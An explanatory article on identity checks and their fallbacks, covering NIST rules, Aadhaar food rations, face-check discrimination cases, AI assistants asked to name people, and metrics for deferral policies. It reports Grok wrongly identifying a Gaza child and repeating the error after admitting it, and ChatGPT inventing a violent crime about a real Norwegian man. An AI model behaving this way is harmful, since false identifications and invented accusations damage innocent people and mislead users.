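The 2025 guidelines have three levels of assurance. The highest requires an applicant to attend in person, or at a supervised kiosk, and to give a biometric sample. At the middle level, an applicant can prove their identity in three ways:

- Software compares the applicant's face or another biometric with their identity document.
- The applicant uses a digital credential or logs in to an account linked to their evidence.
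- A trained person compares the faces, or the applicant returns a code sent to a checked address.

Someone who doesn't want software to scan their face can therefore reach the middle level if the service offers another way to prove their identity. The guidelines recommend, but don't require, that services offer more than one way and provide a trusted referee, a staff member trained to make decisions about people who can't complete the usual process. Trusted referees are meant for people such as disabled or homeless applicants, victims of identity theft and people displaced by disasters.

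A service that uses referees must test them every year on comparing faces and record their reasons for refusing anyone. Their training should cover real attacks, such as an applicant posing as a twin or another relative. Such training is better than relying on experience, since long-serving passport staff did no better than students at choosing from candidate lists.

Someone else can also vouch for the applicant. This "applicant reference" must first prove their own identity to at least the same level. Services must accept references for people under 18 and may accept them for adults.

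Services must document how they handle errors and provide a complaints process that is easy to find and use when a check fails. If a service searches its records for duplicate faces, it must have a person review a match before refusing anyone, because the match may be a twin.

NIST's rules are firmer for people who already have an account, because services must always offer them an alternative to biometric login. New applicants have no such guarantee, so a service could apparently follow the rules while offering them only face matching and a complaints process. This leniency is odd because new applicants have no password or registered device to fall back on.

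An alternative can also be too slow to use. In comments published by the privacy group EPIC, civil liberties campaigners responding to a proposed regulation describe how US states adopted face checks from the firm ID.me for unemployment claims during the pandemic. Claimants could either upload their documents and a selfie or wait online for hours. The campaigners did not consider the wait a meaningful alternative.

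### Border gates

If an electronic passport gate can't match the traveller's face to the photograph on the passport's chip, or can't read the chip, it stays shut and the traveller goes to a border officer. A gate that rejected 1% of genuine travellers would send about three people from a flight of 300 to the officer. This is a good fallback for them because the officer is a few metres away and can ask questions or accept other documents.

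It is less clear that the officer would stop an impostor using a lookalike's passport. In the experiment described earlier, Australian passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs, so an impostor might be more likely to get past the officer than the gate.

A failure at the gate is useful evidence that a traveller may be an impostor. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor and the gate stops nearly all of them, along with 1% of genuine travellers. About one in 100 of the people sent to the desk is then an impostor, which is 100 times the rate among all travellers. Officers should know whether the gate rejected the face or failed to read the chip. Knowing that it rejected the face probably won't make them much better at comparing faces, since a "different people" label barely helped volunteers, but it gives them a reason to ask more questions and examine the passport.

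### Fingerprints and food rations in India

Since 2010, India's Aadhaar programme has given residents a unique identity number linked to their biometrics, and by 2021 it had issued almost 1.3 billion. Many states use it in the Public Distribution System, which supplies subsidised food through local shops. The customer puts a finger on a reader, and the system checks the print against the national record.

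The check is meant to stop shopkeepers from claiming grain for customers who don't exist. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) distinguishes this "identity fraud" from "quantity fraud", in which a real customer gets less than their full ration. A shopkeeper can scan a real customer's fingerprint and still keep some of the grain.

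*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports the effects of the fingerprint checks in the state of Jharkhand. The state introduced them first in randomly chosen sub-districts, in an experiment covering about 15 million people. The checks alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. They made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and people who had not previously registered an ID with the programme received about 10% less.

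The state then used these transaction records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and cut its deliveries accordingly. Losses to corruption fell sharply, but so did the rations people received. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. The evidence on this stage is weaker than the evidence on the checks, because the state did not introduce the new deliveries at random. Still, the two stages together suggest that the savings came from the accounting the checks made possible, and that some people entitled to food received less as a result.

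As a fallback, Jharkhand's system was supposed to send a one-time password to the customer's phone if the fingerprint check failed. But few customers had a reliable phone number correctly linked to their Aadhaar record, so those who most needed the fallback often couldn't use it. This team and other researchers found that people needed several trips to collect their rations. Newspapers also reported starvation deaths in households that had lost rations because they couldn't link an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

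Another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh, used simpler fallbacks when it introduced biometric smartcards for paying public works wages and pensions. If the reader failed, staff could take the fingerprint on paper or a trusted local official could confirm the payment. Neither option required the customer to own anything. Muralidharan and colleagues report that these options appear to have reduced exclusion significantly. A randomised trial of the smartcards, covering 157 sub-districts and about 19 million people, found less delay and less theft, according to Tech Policy Press. The two states' programmes differed in many ways, so the fallbacks explain only part of the contrast.

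A fallback of this kind needs an honest operator. In the ration system, the shopkeeper is the likely cheat, so letting the shopkeeper approve failed scans would allow the cheating that the scans are meant to prevent. Paper fingerprints at least leave a record that an auditor can check later.

The researchers also recommend measuring customers' experiences as they happen, so that officials notice exclusion quickly. Administrative records can't reveal exclusion, because a missing transaction looks the same whether the state has removed a fictitious customer or turned away someone who needed food. Tech Policy Press reports that economists dispute the savings credited to Aadhaar for this reason, and that no independent study has cleanly separated the two cases.

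Some services don't need to know who someone is. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that when the aim is to vaccinate as many people as possible, giving a dose to the "wrong" person does little harm. The service can then drop the identity check, so that nobody is turned away for failing it.

### A courier and a bank customer

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. Couriers had to pass face checks to use the app, and Manjang, who is Black, repeatedly had trouble with them. Uber Eats removed him from the app in 2021, so he could no longer work there, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*.

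He brought a claim that October for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. The company tried to have it struck out, but the employment tribunal refused (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*). The two sides settled in 2024 for an undisclosed sum, and Manjang is back at work for the company. The case never reached a full hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased or the company had broken the law.

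Uber Eats said that people were involved in its checks, but according to Biometric Update, Manjang claimed that nobody had reviewed his. If he was right, the company's procedures included human review but he didn't get it. Asking for more selfies was no substitute for that review, and his union said the number requested amounted to racial harassment. A courier loses income every day the account is closed, so a company could let someone with a good record keep working while a person reviews the failure. Manjang's claim took about two and a half years to settle.

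In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to a branch of ICICI Bank in India to open an account. The bank's digital procedure required a "live photograph", and staff told her to blink to show that she was a living person and not a picture. NDTV reports that her injuries made this impossible. Staff still insisted on the test, which was designed for a camera, even though she was there in person. The bank later made an exception for her.

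She and other petitioners went to India's Supreme Court, which on 30 April 2025 ordered regulators to make digital identity checks accessible to disabled people (Simte, *Access Denied?*, 2025). Among its 20 directions, the court told the central bank to issue guidance on ways to prove "liveness" other than blinking. The central bank had amended its rules by mid-August, according to Chambers and Partners' *Employment 2025* (2025). This remedy helps more people than Manjang's settlement because it changes the procedure for every customer, including those who could never afford to sue.

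### Failing on purpose

A lenient fallback also helps impostors, who can fail the main check on purpose to reach it. If the main check accepts 0.1% of impostors and the fallback accepts 5%, then out of 1,000 impostors, one would get through the main check and 50 would get through the fallback.

The table adds 100,000 genuine applicants, 2% of whom fail the main check. The impostors try the main check first and then the fallback.

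| Design | Impostors accepted | Genuine people locked out |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 1 | 2,000 |
| Fallback accepts 5% of impostors and 95% of genuine people | 51 | 100 |
| Same fallback, main check ten times stricter | 50 | at least 100 |
| Fallback accepts 0.5% of impostors and 80% of genuine people | 6 | 400 |

Making the main check ten times stricter stops only one more impostor, because the others use the fallback. An organisation that advertises a very accurate face check may therefore be no more secure than its telephone helpline, if people who fail the face check can prove their identity by phone instead.

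A face check and a check by staff can be compared fairly only if both error rates describe the same kind of attack. The US guidelines let a face check accept one in 10,000 strangers who show their own faces, but almost 7% of attempts that use a mask, a photograph or something similar. Against such attempts, the face check may be no stronger than a careful member of staff.

An impostor can also pass a face comparison by putting their own photograph on a forged document. The guidelines allow software that inspects physical documents to accept up to 10% of fakes. Documents with a digital signature, such as passports with a chip, are much harder to forge. Services must also compare the applicant's details with official or other reliable records, but accurate stolen details can pass this check. Impostors can also fool human reviewers on video calls by using software to feed in faked video. The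 guidelines call for staff to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face.

How hard a route is to cheat depends on what each attempt costs as well as how often attempts succeed. If an attempt on the main check costs an attacker $2 and works 0.1% of the time, a success costs $2,000 on average. A success on a fallback costs the same if attempts work 5% of the time but cost $100 each. Posted codes raise the cost of each attempt, because an attacker can submit thousands of selfies from a laptop but would need to intercept thousands of letters. Temoshok and colleagues accept posted codes because they deter large-scale attacks, but warn that relatives, close associates and people who fraudulently redirect mail can still intercept them.

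ID.me disagrees with this approach. In comments to NIST, the company argued that face matching, combined with a search for duplicate faces, was the only effective defence against large-scale fraud, and that preventing $200 billion to $500 billion of losses a year would help pay for better customer service. ID.me sells these checks, so it has a financial interest in their use. But it has a point about duplicates, since a posted code can't reveal that one person has applied under 50 names.

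A duplicate search can also flag people wrongly, however. The guidelines allow this for up to one in 1,000 people, which would be 10,000 people in a programme with 10 million applicants. They leave the search optional, and the human review they require keeps most of the search's benefit without letting its result alone decide a case.

### Building a fallback

Some rules follow for anyone designing these checks:

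- At least one fallback should require different things from the main check. A phone code doesn't help people without phones, and another selfie doesn't help someone whose injuries caused the first failure.
- The fallback should cost an attacker about as much per success as the main check, for the kinds of attack the service expects. The owner should test both with people trying to cheat.
- Services should count attempts across all routes together. Otherwise an impostor who has used up the selfies can start afresh on the helpline.
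- The service should tell the account holder about a successful fallback through a separate channel, so that a victim can object.
- Where a weak fallback is unavoidable, the service can limit what it unlocks. Someone could receive this month's benefit but have to prove more before changing the bank account it goes to.

Account recovery after a lost password or phone needs the same care, because it is another way around the main check. NIST lets services recover an account by repeating the identity check at its original level, or by using codes saved in advance or sent to a trusted contact. The service must notify the account holder of every recovery. The rules allow recovery to take much longer than logging in, which is reasonable when the person is an attacker but hard on someone who needs a payment that day.

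Some services choose security over account recovery. IDPro, an association for digital identity professionals, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who loses the password, the registered devices and the backup codes loses the account permanently. That may be tolerable for a discussion site, but a pension office could not reasonably do the same.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when an elderly or disabled person needs a relative to vouch for them, read their post or hold their phone, because a dishonest relative can use the same access to steal from them. Notices don't help if the relative opens the letters. A private interview with a trained referee can help, and the US guidelines require referees to learn the signs of coercion. But someone who can't travel or use a video call may depend on that relative to arrange the interview.

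Some people have no documents, fixed address or phone, and nobody who can vouch for them. Any process that accepts them without other evidence will also accept an impostor who tells the same story. The service therefore has to decide how much fraud to tolerate to avoid turning them away, weighing the harm of each error as it does in deciding when to refer a match. For food or emergency shelter, it should tolerate a good deal, because a false claim uses up a meal or a bed, while a wrong refusal can endanger someone's life.

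## What should AI assistants do when asked who someone is?

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok accept photographs, so anyone can show them a stranger's face and ask for a name. People also ask them about names that several people share, and companies use them to handle callers who claim to own an account. Unlike a police system, an assistant answering from what it learned in training has no list of enrolled people and no tested threshold.

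### Doubt and privacy

An assistant may have two reasons not to name the person in a photograph. The model may not know who it is, because the picture is poor or the person is obscure. Naming the person may also violate their privacy. A stalker could use the name to find a woman photographed on a train, and the harm is greater if the name is correct. A sharper picture can make the model more certain, but the privacy concern remains.

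Users can't tell from a flat refusal why an assistant won't name someone. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, says that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images" and will refuse if asked. Claude would therefore give the same refusal for a clear portrait of a president and an unrecognisable blur, and the user wouldn't know whether it could have recognised the face. The guide also lists this rule among Claude's limitations, next to mistakes in counting objects, which makes the policy easy to mistake for an inability.

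Declining to name anyone from their face protects privacy, because an assistant that refused only when it recognised a private person would reveal with each refusal that it had recognised someone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, applies the same reasoning to confidential instructions, where a refusal to disclose them should not reveal anything about their contents. But a user with a bad photograph needs to know that it is bad. The assistant can say so without revealing anything about the person, by explaining that it doesn't name anyone from their face and adding that this picture is too blurred to show much.

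### What the companies' rules cover

Anthropic's rule makes no exception for famous people. OpenAI's rules mostly cover larger-scale uses. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban facial recognition databases built without people's consent and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. They also ban profiling people or distributing their private information without authorisation. They have no specific rule for a user who asks about a face in a single photograph.

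OpenAI's developer guide, *Images and vision*, doesn't list naming people as a limitation. Its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* tells users that if an image is unclear, the model "will do its best to interpret it". That is reasonable for a smudged receipt but a poor default for a face, because the model's best guess may be an innocent person's name.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec bars models from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online, but allows information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. A model may give a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal one. A stranger's name probably counts as private when the user has only the face, though this depends on context. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how models should handle unsupported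 premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes are relevant here. For example, a user who asks for the name of "the thief in this picture" has assumed that the person is a thief.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. The policy restricts users but does not specify how Gemini should answer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Its introduction does not list identifying people as a category, although some such requests could count as malicious use.

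Written rules don't always predict how models behave. An informal 2025 test gave several models a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, walking with his wife, Priscilla Chan. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name them, although OpenAI's guides list no such limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash named both correctly, while Mistral Small 3.2 mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. The prompt asked only for names, which left little room to express doubt, and one photograph isn't enough to rank the models. But the test shows that a model can misidentify someone when it does answer.

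### Should famous people be an exception?

OpenAI faced this question in 2023, before it released image input widely. It tested how well its GPT-4V model could name celebrities, politicians, semi-private people and private individuals. A company researcher said at the time that the model mostly recognised public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It could identify OpenAI's chief executive but not other employees. OpenAI held the feature back. Deccan Herald reports that a blind user was disappointed when his app began to obscure faces, and felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

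His objection is good, since a sighted person who sees a president's photograph in a newspaper knows at once who it is. But a model has to identify someone before it can tell whether they are famous. It would give a private person who looks like a politician the politician's name, and the exception for famous people would not protect them because the model would have applied it to the wrong person.

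A caption is often a better source than the face. If a news photograph has a caption or the person is wearing a name badge, the assistant can report the printed name and where it appears, and the user can check it. This would meet much of the blind user's need without face recognition, although Anthropic's one-sentence rule, read literally, doesn't allow it.

### Can a model tell how sure it is?

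*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) compared open-source multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, with specialised face recognition systems. It used six standard collections of faces, some of which test differences in age or pose. Without extra training for the task, the multimodal models picked up useful cues but lagged behind the specialised systems where the task demanded high precision. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

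A model that names faces from memory will also be shown people it has never learned to recognise. Suppose users submit 1,000 photographs, and the model knows the people in 100 of them. It names 90 of those correctly and leaves the other 10 unnamed, but it also gives names to 90 of the 900 people it doesn't know. Half of the 180 names it gives are then wrong, although a test using only celebrities it knows would have put its accuracy at 90%.

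The damage would be smaller if the model expressed less confidence in its wrong answers. Recent tests of this are mixed:

- *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about images and got 55.6% right. Every answer fell in the top confidence band, so a rule that blocked low-confidence answers would have blocked nothing. The figure came from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which may exaggerate confidence when answers are short.
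- *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy at telling real portraits from artificial ones. Most models tested in June were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 87.5% confidence and 58.3% accuracy. The best models in July were nearly calibrated, and the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.1 percentage points.
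- *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment that varied parts of a model's reasoning and measured how much its stated confidence changed. In 64–73% of cases, its confidence in what it had seen hardly moved. After training meant to improve calibration, that share rose to 70–79%.

The July result is encouraging, but checking that average confidence matches average accuracy is a weak test. A model that claimed 80% confidence in every answer and got 80% right would pass, but its confidence wouldn't help a user tell which answers were wrong. None of these tests asked models to name people. Until someone runs a test that does, and includes people the models can't know, an assistant's claim to be fairly sure whose face it sees should be given little weight.

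### Two misidentifications

In August 2025, users of X asked Grok about a news photograph of a severely malnourished girl in Gaza. Grok identified her as a different child, photographed in Yemen in 2018. The answer spread, and critics accused a French member of parliament of disinformation for having posted the picture. Grok admitted the error when challenged but repeated it the next day.

The users were treating a chatbot as a fact-checker, which is common and risky. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven chatbots for the place, date and source of ten press photographs, and they often answered incorrectly, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Mistaking where a picture was taken can easily lead a chatbot to misidentify the people in it.

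The other case involved a name and no photograph. A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, and it described him as the perpetrator of a serious violent crime that never happened. The answer also included correct details about his children and home town, which made it more believable. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved by adding web search. Web search probably helps with people who appear in reliable sources, but noyb objected that the false information could remain inside the model.

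He found the error only because he had looked himself up. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026) points out that users have no easy way to check what popular chatbots might produce about their names. An applicant rejected because a chatbot gave an employer false information about them may never learn the reason.

### Two requests and four answers

Suppose a householder uploads a blurred image from a doorbell camera and asks who the man taking a parcel is. In another invented example, a landlord asks whether an applicant named Daniel Reyes has a criminal record. Forty adults in the country have that name, and newspapers have reported that one of them was convicted of fraud. The table gives the likely result of each answer, based on prediction rather than experiment.

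| Answer | The blurred picture | The shared name |
|---|---|---|
| A guess | The householder accuses the man named | The landlord rejects the applicant |
| A hedged guess | The householder looks up the man named, sees a resemblance and accuses him | The landlord rejects the applicant to be safe |
| A clarifying question | The householder looks for a sharper picture | The landlord supplies an age, town or job |
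| A bare refusal | The householder tries another chatbot or a face search site | The landlord finds the conviction online, with no warning about namesakes |

A hedged guess may do almost as much harm as a plain one, because the householder can easily drop the "possibly" when repeating the name to neighbours. Checking the name against photographs online doesn't help much, because the resemblance that caused the model's error will also mislead the householder.

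The assistant should ask the landlord a clarifying question, because the landlord probably has the missing facts. Based on the name alone, the chance that the applicant is the convicted man is one in 40, or 2.5%. If the applicant comes from the convicted man's town and one other Daniel Reyes lives there, the chance rises to 50%, and a date of birth could show which of the two he is. If the assistant doesn't ask, it is likely to assume the applicant is the convicted man, because a fraud trial generates far more text than the lives of the other 39. If the landlord knows nothing more, the assistant should explain that several people have the name and suggest a formal check with the applicant's consent. Even after the landlord has established which man it is, privacy may limit what the assistant should say.

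If the assistant wouldn't name a stranger even from a sharp picture, asking the householder for a sharper one would be misleading. It would do better to say that the picture is unclear and that it wouldn't name the man from a clear one either, describe his clothes, and suggest saving the original recording for the police. Asking why the householder wants the name would not help much, because a stalker can invent a good reason.

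Many questions about people who share a name need no clarification. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born almost certainly means the basketball player, not the computer scientist. The assistant can answer and mention which one it has assumed, since a wrong assumption would waste only a few seconds of the user's time. The assistant should ask which person the user means when the likely harm of a wrong answer exceeds the trouble of replying to the question. This is usually the case for questions about crimes, debts or illness.

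### When a caller claims to own the account

An agent that can act on an account may be talking to the account's owner, a relative, or a thief who has bought the owner's details. Speaking fluently and knowing the owner's date of birth is weak evidence that a caller is genuine. Suppose that giving an impostor control of the account would cost the owner $5,000. Even if the agent is 99.5% sure that the caller is genuine, acting without another check has an expected loss of $25. A $5 call with a member of staff would therefore be worthwhile, and a code sent to the registered phone is cheaper.

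The agent should rely on the account's verification step, such as a login or a code, and not on its impression of the caller. OpenAI's models already treat authority similarly. The application labels each message as coming from the developer or the user, and according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the model doesn't set these labels. A caller gains no authority by typing "I am the branch manager." Identity can work the same way if the application runs the login and passes the result to the agent.

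Until the caller has passed that step, the agent can still do whatever is safe regardless of who is asking. For a bank, the requests might divide like this:

| Request | Harm if the caller is an impostor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | None | Answer |
| Freeze a lost card | A nuisance that the owner can undo | Freeze it and notify the owner |
| Read out the balance | A loss of privacy | Require a login or code |
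| Change the registered phone number | Loss of the account | Require a login or code, and notify the old number |

An agent can leak information even while refusing a request. "Is your address still 12 Elm Street?" gives a thief the address, and "that date of birth is wrong" helps a thief who is guessing. The Model Spec tells models to avoid sharing private data, or opening up new access to it, without explicit authorisation. Changing the phone number on an account opens up new access, because future verification codes will go to the new number.

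Some callers will fail an identity check through no fault of their own, often because they have lost the phone that receives the codes. The agent should pass them to staff who can use one of the service's fallback methods. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a shop's assistant that can't authorize refunds tells the customer that a member of staff must approve them. OpenAI's usage policies ban customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as banking, housing and medicine without human review.

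The handover note should contain facts, such as the caller having failed the code twice and reporting a lost phone, but not the agent's opinion that the caller seems genuine. In the face matching experiments, a "same person" label made reviewers more willing to accept a false match, and an agent's verdict could have the same effect on the employee who takes the call.

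## How can we tell whether a deferral policy works?

A bank that passes doubtful callers to staff, or a police force that sends weak matches to a reviewer, needs to know whether this improves decisions. Standard tests can't show that because they measure only the cases the machine decides by itself.

### Error against coverage

Testers take cases with known answers and plot the selective error against coverage at every possible confidence cut-off, which gives the risk-coverage curve. The earlier example of 1,000 cases gave four points on such a curve, from an error of 0.5% at 60% coverage to 4.7% at full coverage.

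Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it, where smaller is better. Franc and colleagues explain that this area is the selective error to expect if someone picked the coverage at random, which no system owner does. If a passport gate has to decide 95% of cases, its error rate at 30% coverage is irrelevant.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that the area under the curve also gives too much weight to very confident mistakes. If the system is wrong about its most confident case, the selective error starts at 100% and is still 33% after two correct answers, so one mistake dominates the start of the curve. They propose generalized risk instead, which divides the mistakes among the decided cases by *all* cases, including those the system refers. The table compares two invented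 systems on ten cases, averaging each measure over the ten possible cut-offs.

| System | Mistakes, by rank of confidence | Average selective error | Average generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st and 10th | 30% | 11% |
| B | 4th, 5th and 6th | 26% | 18% |

System B makes more mistakes than System A, and it more often gives a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one. It still does better on selective error. A does better on generalized risk, which seems the fairer overall comparison. But an owner who lets the system decide only three cases in ten should choose B, because its three most confident answers are all correct.

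The choice of measure also matters on real data. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six collections of images, and switching measures changed the top three methods on five of them. On one collection, a few very confident mistakes out of 446 put the worse method ahead, and many of the images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled. Face collections have similar labelling errors. If one person has records under two names, a correct match between them looks like a confident false match.

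In a large test, the area under the generalized risk curve is

area = (1 − r) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

Here a is the share of answers that are right, and r is the chance that the system is more confident in a random right answer than in a random mistake. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that two confidence scores taken from the same model have the same a, so the area always ranks them in the same order as r. Reporting both the area and r therefore adds no evidence. In one of the paper's tests, the whole curve favoured one score while the result at the chosen cut-off leaned towards the other, though the gap was too uncertain to settle which was better. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) similarly warns that a policy that does best at 50–70% coverage and worse at 80% can have a good area and still be the wrong choice for an owner who needs 80%.

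### Discarding poor pictures

Researchers test image quality checks with a related curve, the error-versus-discard curve. *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* (Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build it. Testers take pairs of pictures of the same person and set the threshold so that the recognition system misses, say, 5% of the pairs. A quality algorithm rates every picture, and each pair gets the lower of its two ratings. Testers then discard the lowest-rated pairs and recalculate the miss rate for the rest. Discarding 5% of the pairs would remove every miss if the ratings were perfect, but would leave the miss rate at about 5% if they were random.

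The usual summary is the area under the first part of the curve, such as the first 20% of discards. This area depends heavily on the pictures. Schlett and colleagues compared five face quality algorithms, and one of them, SER-FIQ, came last on a collection of web photographs but practically tied for first on a collection of tiny faces. The area also depends on the recognition system. Kail and colleagues used the same network for every uncertainty method in their main comparison, since a more accurate network could make its uncertainty estimates look better than they were.

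Most of these curves measure only misses, so an algorithm could do well without removing the poor pictures that cause false matches. The curves also become unstable when few pairs remain. Schlett and colleagues advise against measuring beyond a discard rate of about 30%, and no real service would accept discarding more than that.

*State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) notes that a system in use rejects pictures below a fixed quality rating, not a fixed share of them. A curve showing the error rate when 10% of pictures are discarded therefore doesn't show how many pictures a camera will reject on a dark winter evening.

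*Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment* (2022) plots a separate error curve for each demographic group and divides each curve by its starting error. This helps to compare how well the quality ratings work for each group, but it hides differences in the groups' actual error rates. If one group's misses fall from 10% to 5% and another's fall from 2% to 1%, both curves fall by half.

### Following referred cases to the end

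None of these curves includes the decisions people make after a referral. For example, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) assigns uncertain images to a radiologist and explicitly does not count them as diagnosed or correctly classified.

Suppose 9,900 genuine users and 100 impostors go through an identity check, with these results:

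| | Accepted | Rejected | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 9,600 | 10 | 290 |
| Impostors | 5 | 65 | 30 |

The system decides 9,680 of 10,000 cases and gets 15 wrong, so its selective error is 0.15%. Suppose reviewers handle the rest, passing 67% of the genuine users and 20% of the impostors. They turn away about 96 genuine users and let in six impostors. The whole process then makes about 117 mistakes, an error rate of 1.2%, and reviewers make almost nine in ten of them.

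The reviewer rates are close to those that Edakoth and colleagues measured when untrained people judged unusually hard pairs of faces. Trained staff who can also ask questions and inspect documents would probably do better. If they passed 95% of the genuine users and 5% of the impostors, the process would make about 31 mistakes. The selective error would be 0.15% in both cases, so it does not measure how well the review works.

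### Harm, groups, queues and worse pictures

Counting every mistake equally can also lead to the wrong policy. The table compares three ways of handling the 320 referred cases, using the harm values from the earlier rule (100 for accepting an impostor, 5 for rejecting a genuine user and 1 for a review).

| Policy for doubtful cases | Impostors accepted | Genuine users rejected | All mistakes | Total loss |
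|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review them | 11 | 106 | 117 | 1,949 |
| Accept them all | 35 | 10 | 45 | 3,550 |
| Reject them all | 5 | 300 | 305 | 2,000 |

Accepting everyone makes the fewest mistakes but has the highest loss. Review has the lowest loss, but only slightly lower than rejecting everyone. Reviewers this weak add little, so the owner would do better to train them or give them more evidence than two photographs.

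*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. Language models set the penalties by judging which wrong answers would do the most damage, and people checked a sample. For half of the questions, the right response was to refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the other half correctly, against 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but its overall score was lower (0.73 against 0.82, where 1 is the best possible). It refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, while Gemini refused 92%. A test with fewer questions that should be refused could change the order, so an agency should test with the mix of cases it expects to see.

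The evaluation should also report coverage and error for each demographic group. Suppose the system refers 2% of genuine users in one group and 8% in another, and its selective error is the same for both. If reviewers wrongly turn away a third of the genuine users they see, 0.7% of genuine users in the first group and 2.7% in the second fail at review, even though the reviewers have the same error rate for both groups.

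Evaluations also need to measure reviewers' time. At five minutes each, 320 referrals take about 27 hours. A team that can handle 350 cases a day could keep up with 320, but if poor pictures raised the number to 400, the backlog would grow by 50 a day, and after two weeks a new case would wait two days. Advance estimates can be far off. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, calculated that referring only the doubtful pictures from wildlife cameras would cut the work from 302 hours a month to about three. The 302 hours assume that every picture takes ten seconds, but the same passage gives one second for easy pictures, which would make the total about 33 hours.

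Finally, testers should keep the thresholds fixed and run the policy again on blurred pictures and on a larger database. If coverage falls and the selective error stays the same, the policy is deferring the doubtful cases and the owner needs more reviewers. If coverage stays the same and the selective error rises, the system is making confident mistakes, and extra reviewers won't help because those cases never reach them.

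### Is "inconclusive" a mistake?

Forensic scientists have long disagreed about a similar problem, which is how to count "inconclusive" answers when calculating an error rate. Examiners may give that answer when they compare fingerprints, handwriting or cartridge cases. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that, under the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* opinion, a judge should ordinarily consider a technique's known or potential error rate before admitting the evidence.

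In one study, 86 handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers. They wrongly attributed the samples to one writer 114 times and answered "inconclusive" 547 times. The table shows the false positive rate calculated in three ways, both for this study and for the 100 impostors in the example above.

| Treatment of inconclusive or referred cases | Handwriting examiners | Impostors in the example |
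|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 114 of 3,166 (3.6%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Include them in the total, but not as errors | 114 of 3,713 (3.1%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Count them as errors | 661 of 3,713 (17.8%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

The handwriting researchers published a false positive rate of 3.1%, with inconclusive answers included in the total. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected that this effectively counts inconclusive answers as correct, and argued for 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted these answers neither as errors nor as correct, and had also reported the rate Kukucka preferred. Still, Kukucka has a point, because each inconclusive answer in the total lowers the false positive rate.

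Kukucka also disputed the 114, because the researchers had counted only definite wrong answers and he wanted to include wrong answers of "probably the same writer". Hicklin and colleagues replied that examiners use these phrases in casework to express different strengths of evidence. That is true, but a police officer may act on a wrong "probably", so an evaluation of a police policy should count it.

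Other studies leave out inconclusive answers, as the FBI's large study of fingerprint examiners did, according to *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019). This rewards caution on hard cases, because an examiner who answered only the ten easiest comparisons could have an error rate of zero. *How to make better forensic decisions* makes the related objection that allowing inconclusive answers adds a second cut-off, and that difficult cases between the two cut-offs get no decision that can be scored.

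*Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* argues that an inconclusive answer is as definite a decision as identification or exclusion. This fits the cost rule, under which abstaining is sometimes the best choice. According to *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Dror and Scurich proposed a middle position in 2020: an inconclusive answer should count as an error only if it fails to meet agreed criteria.

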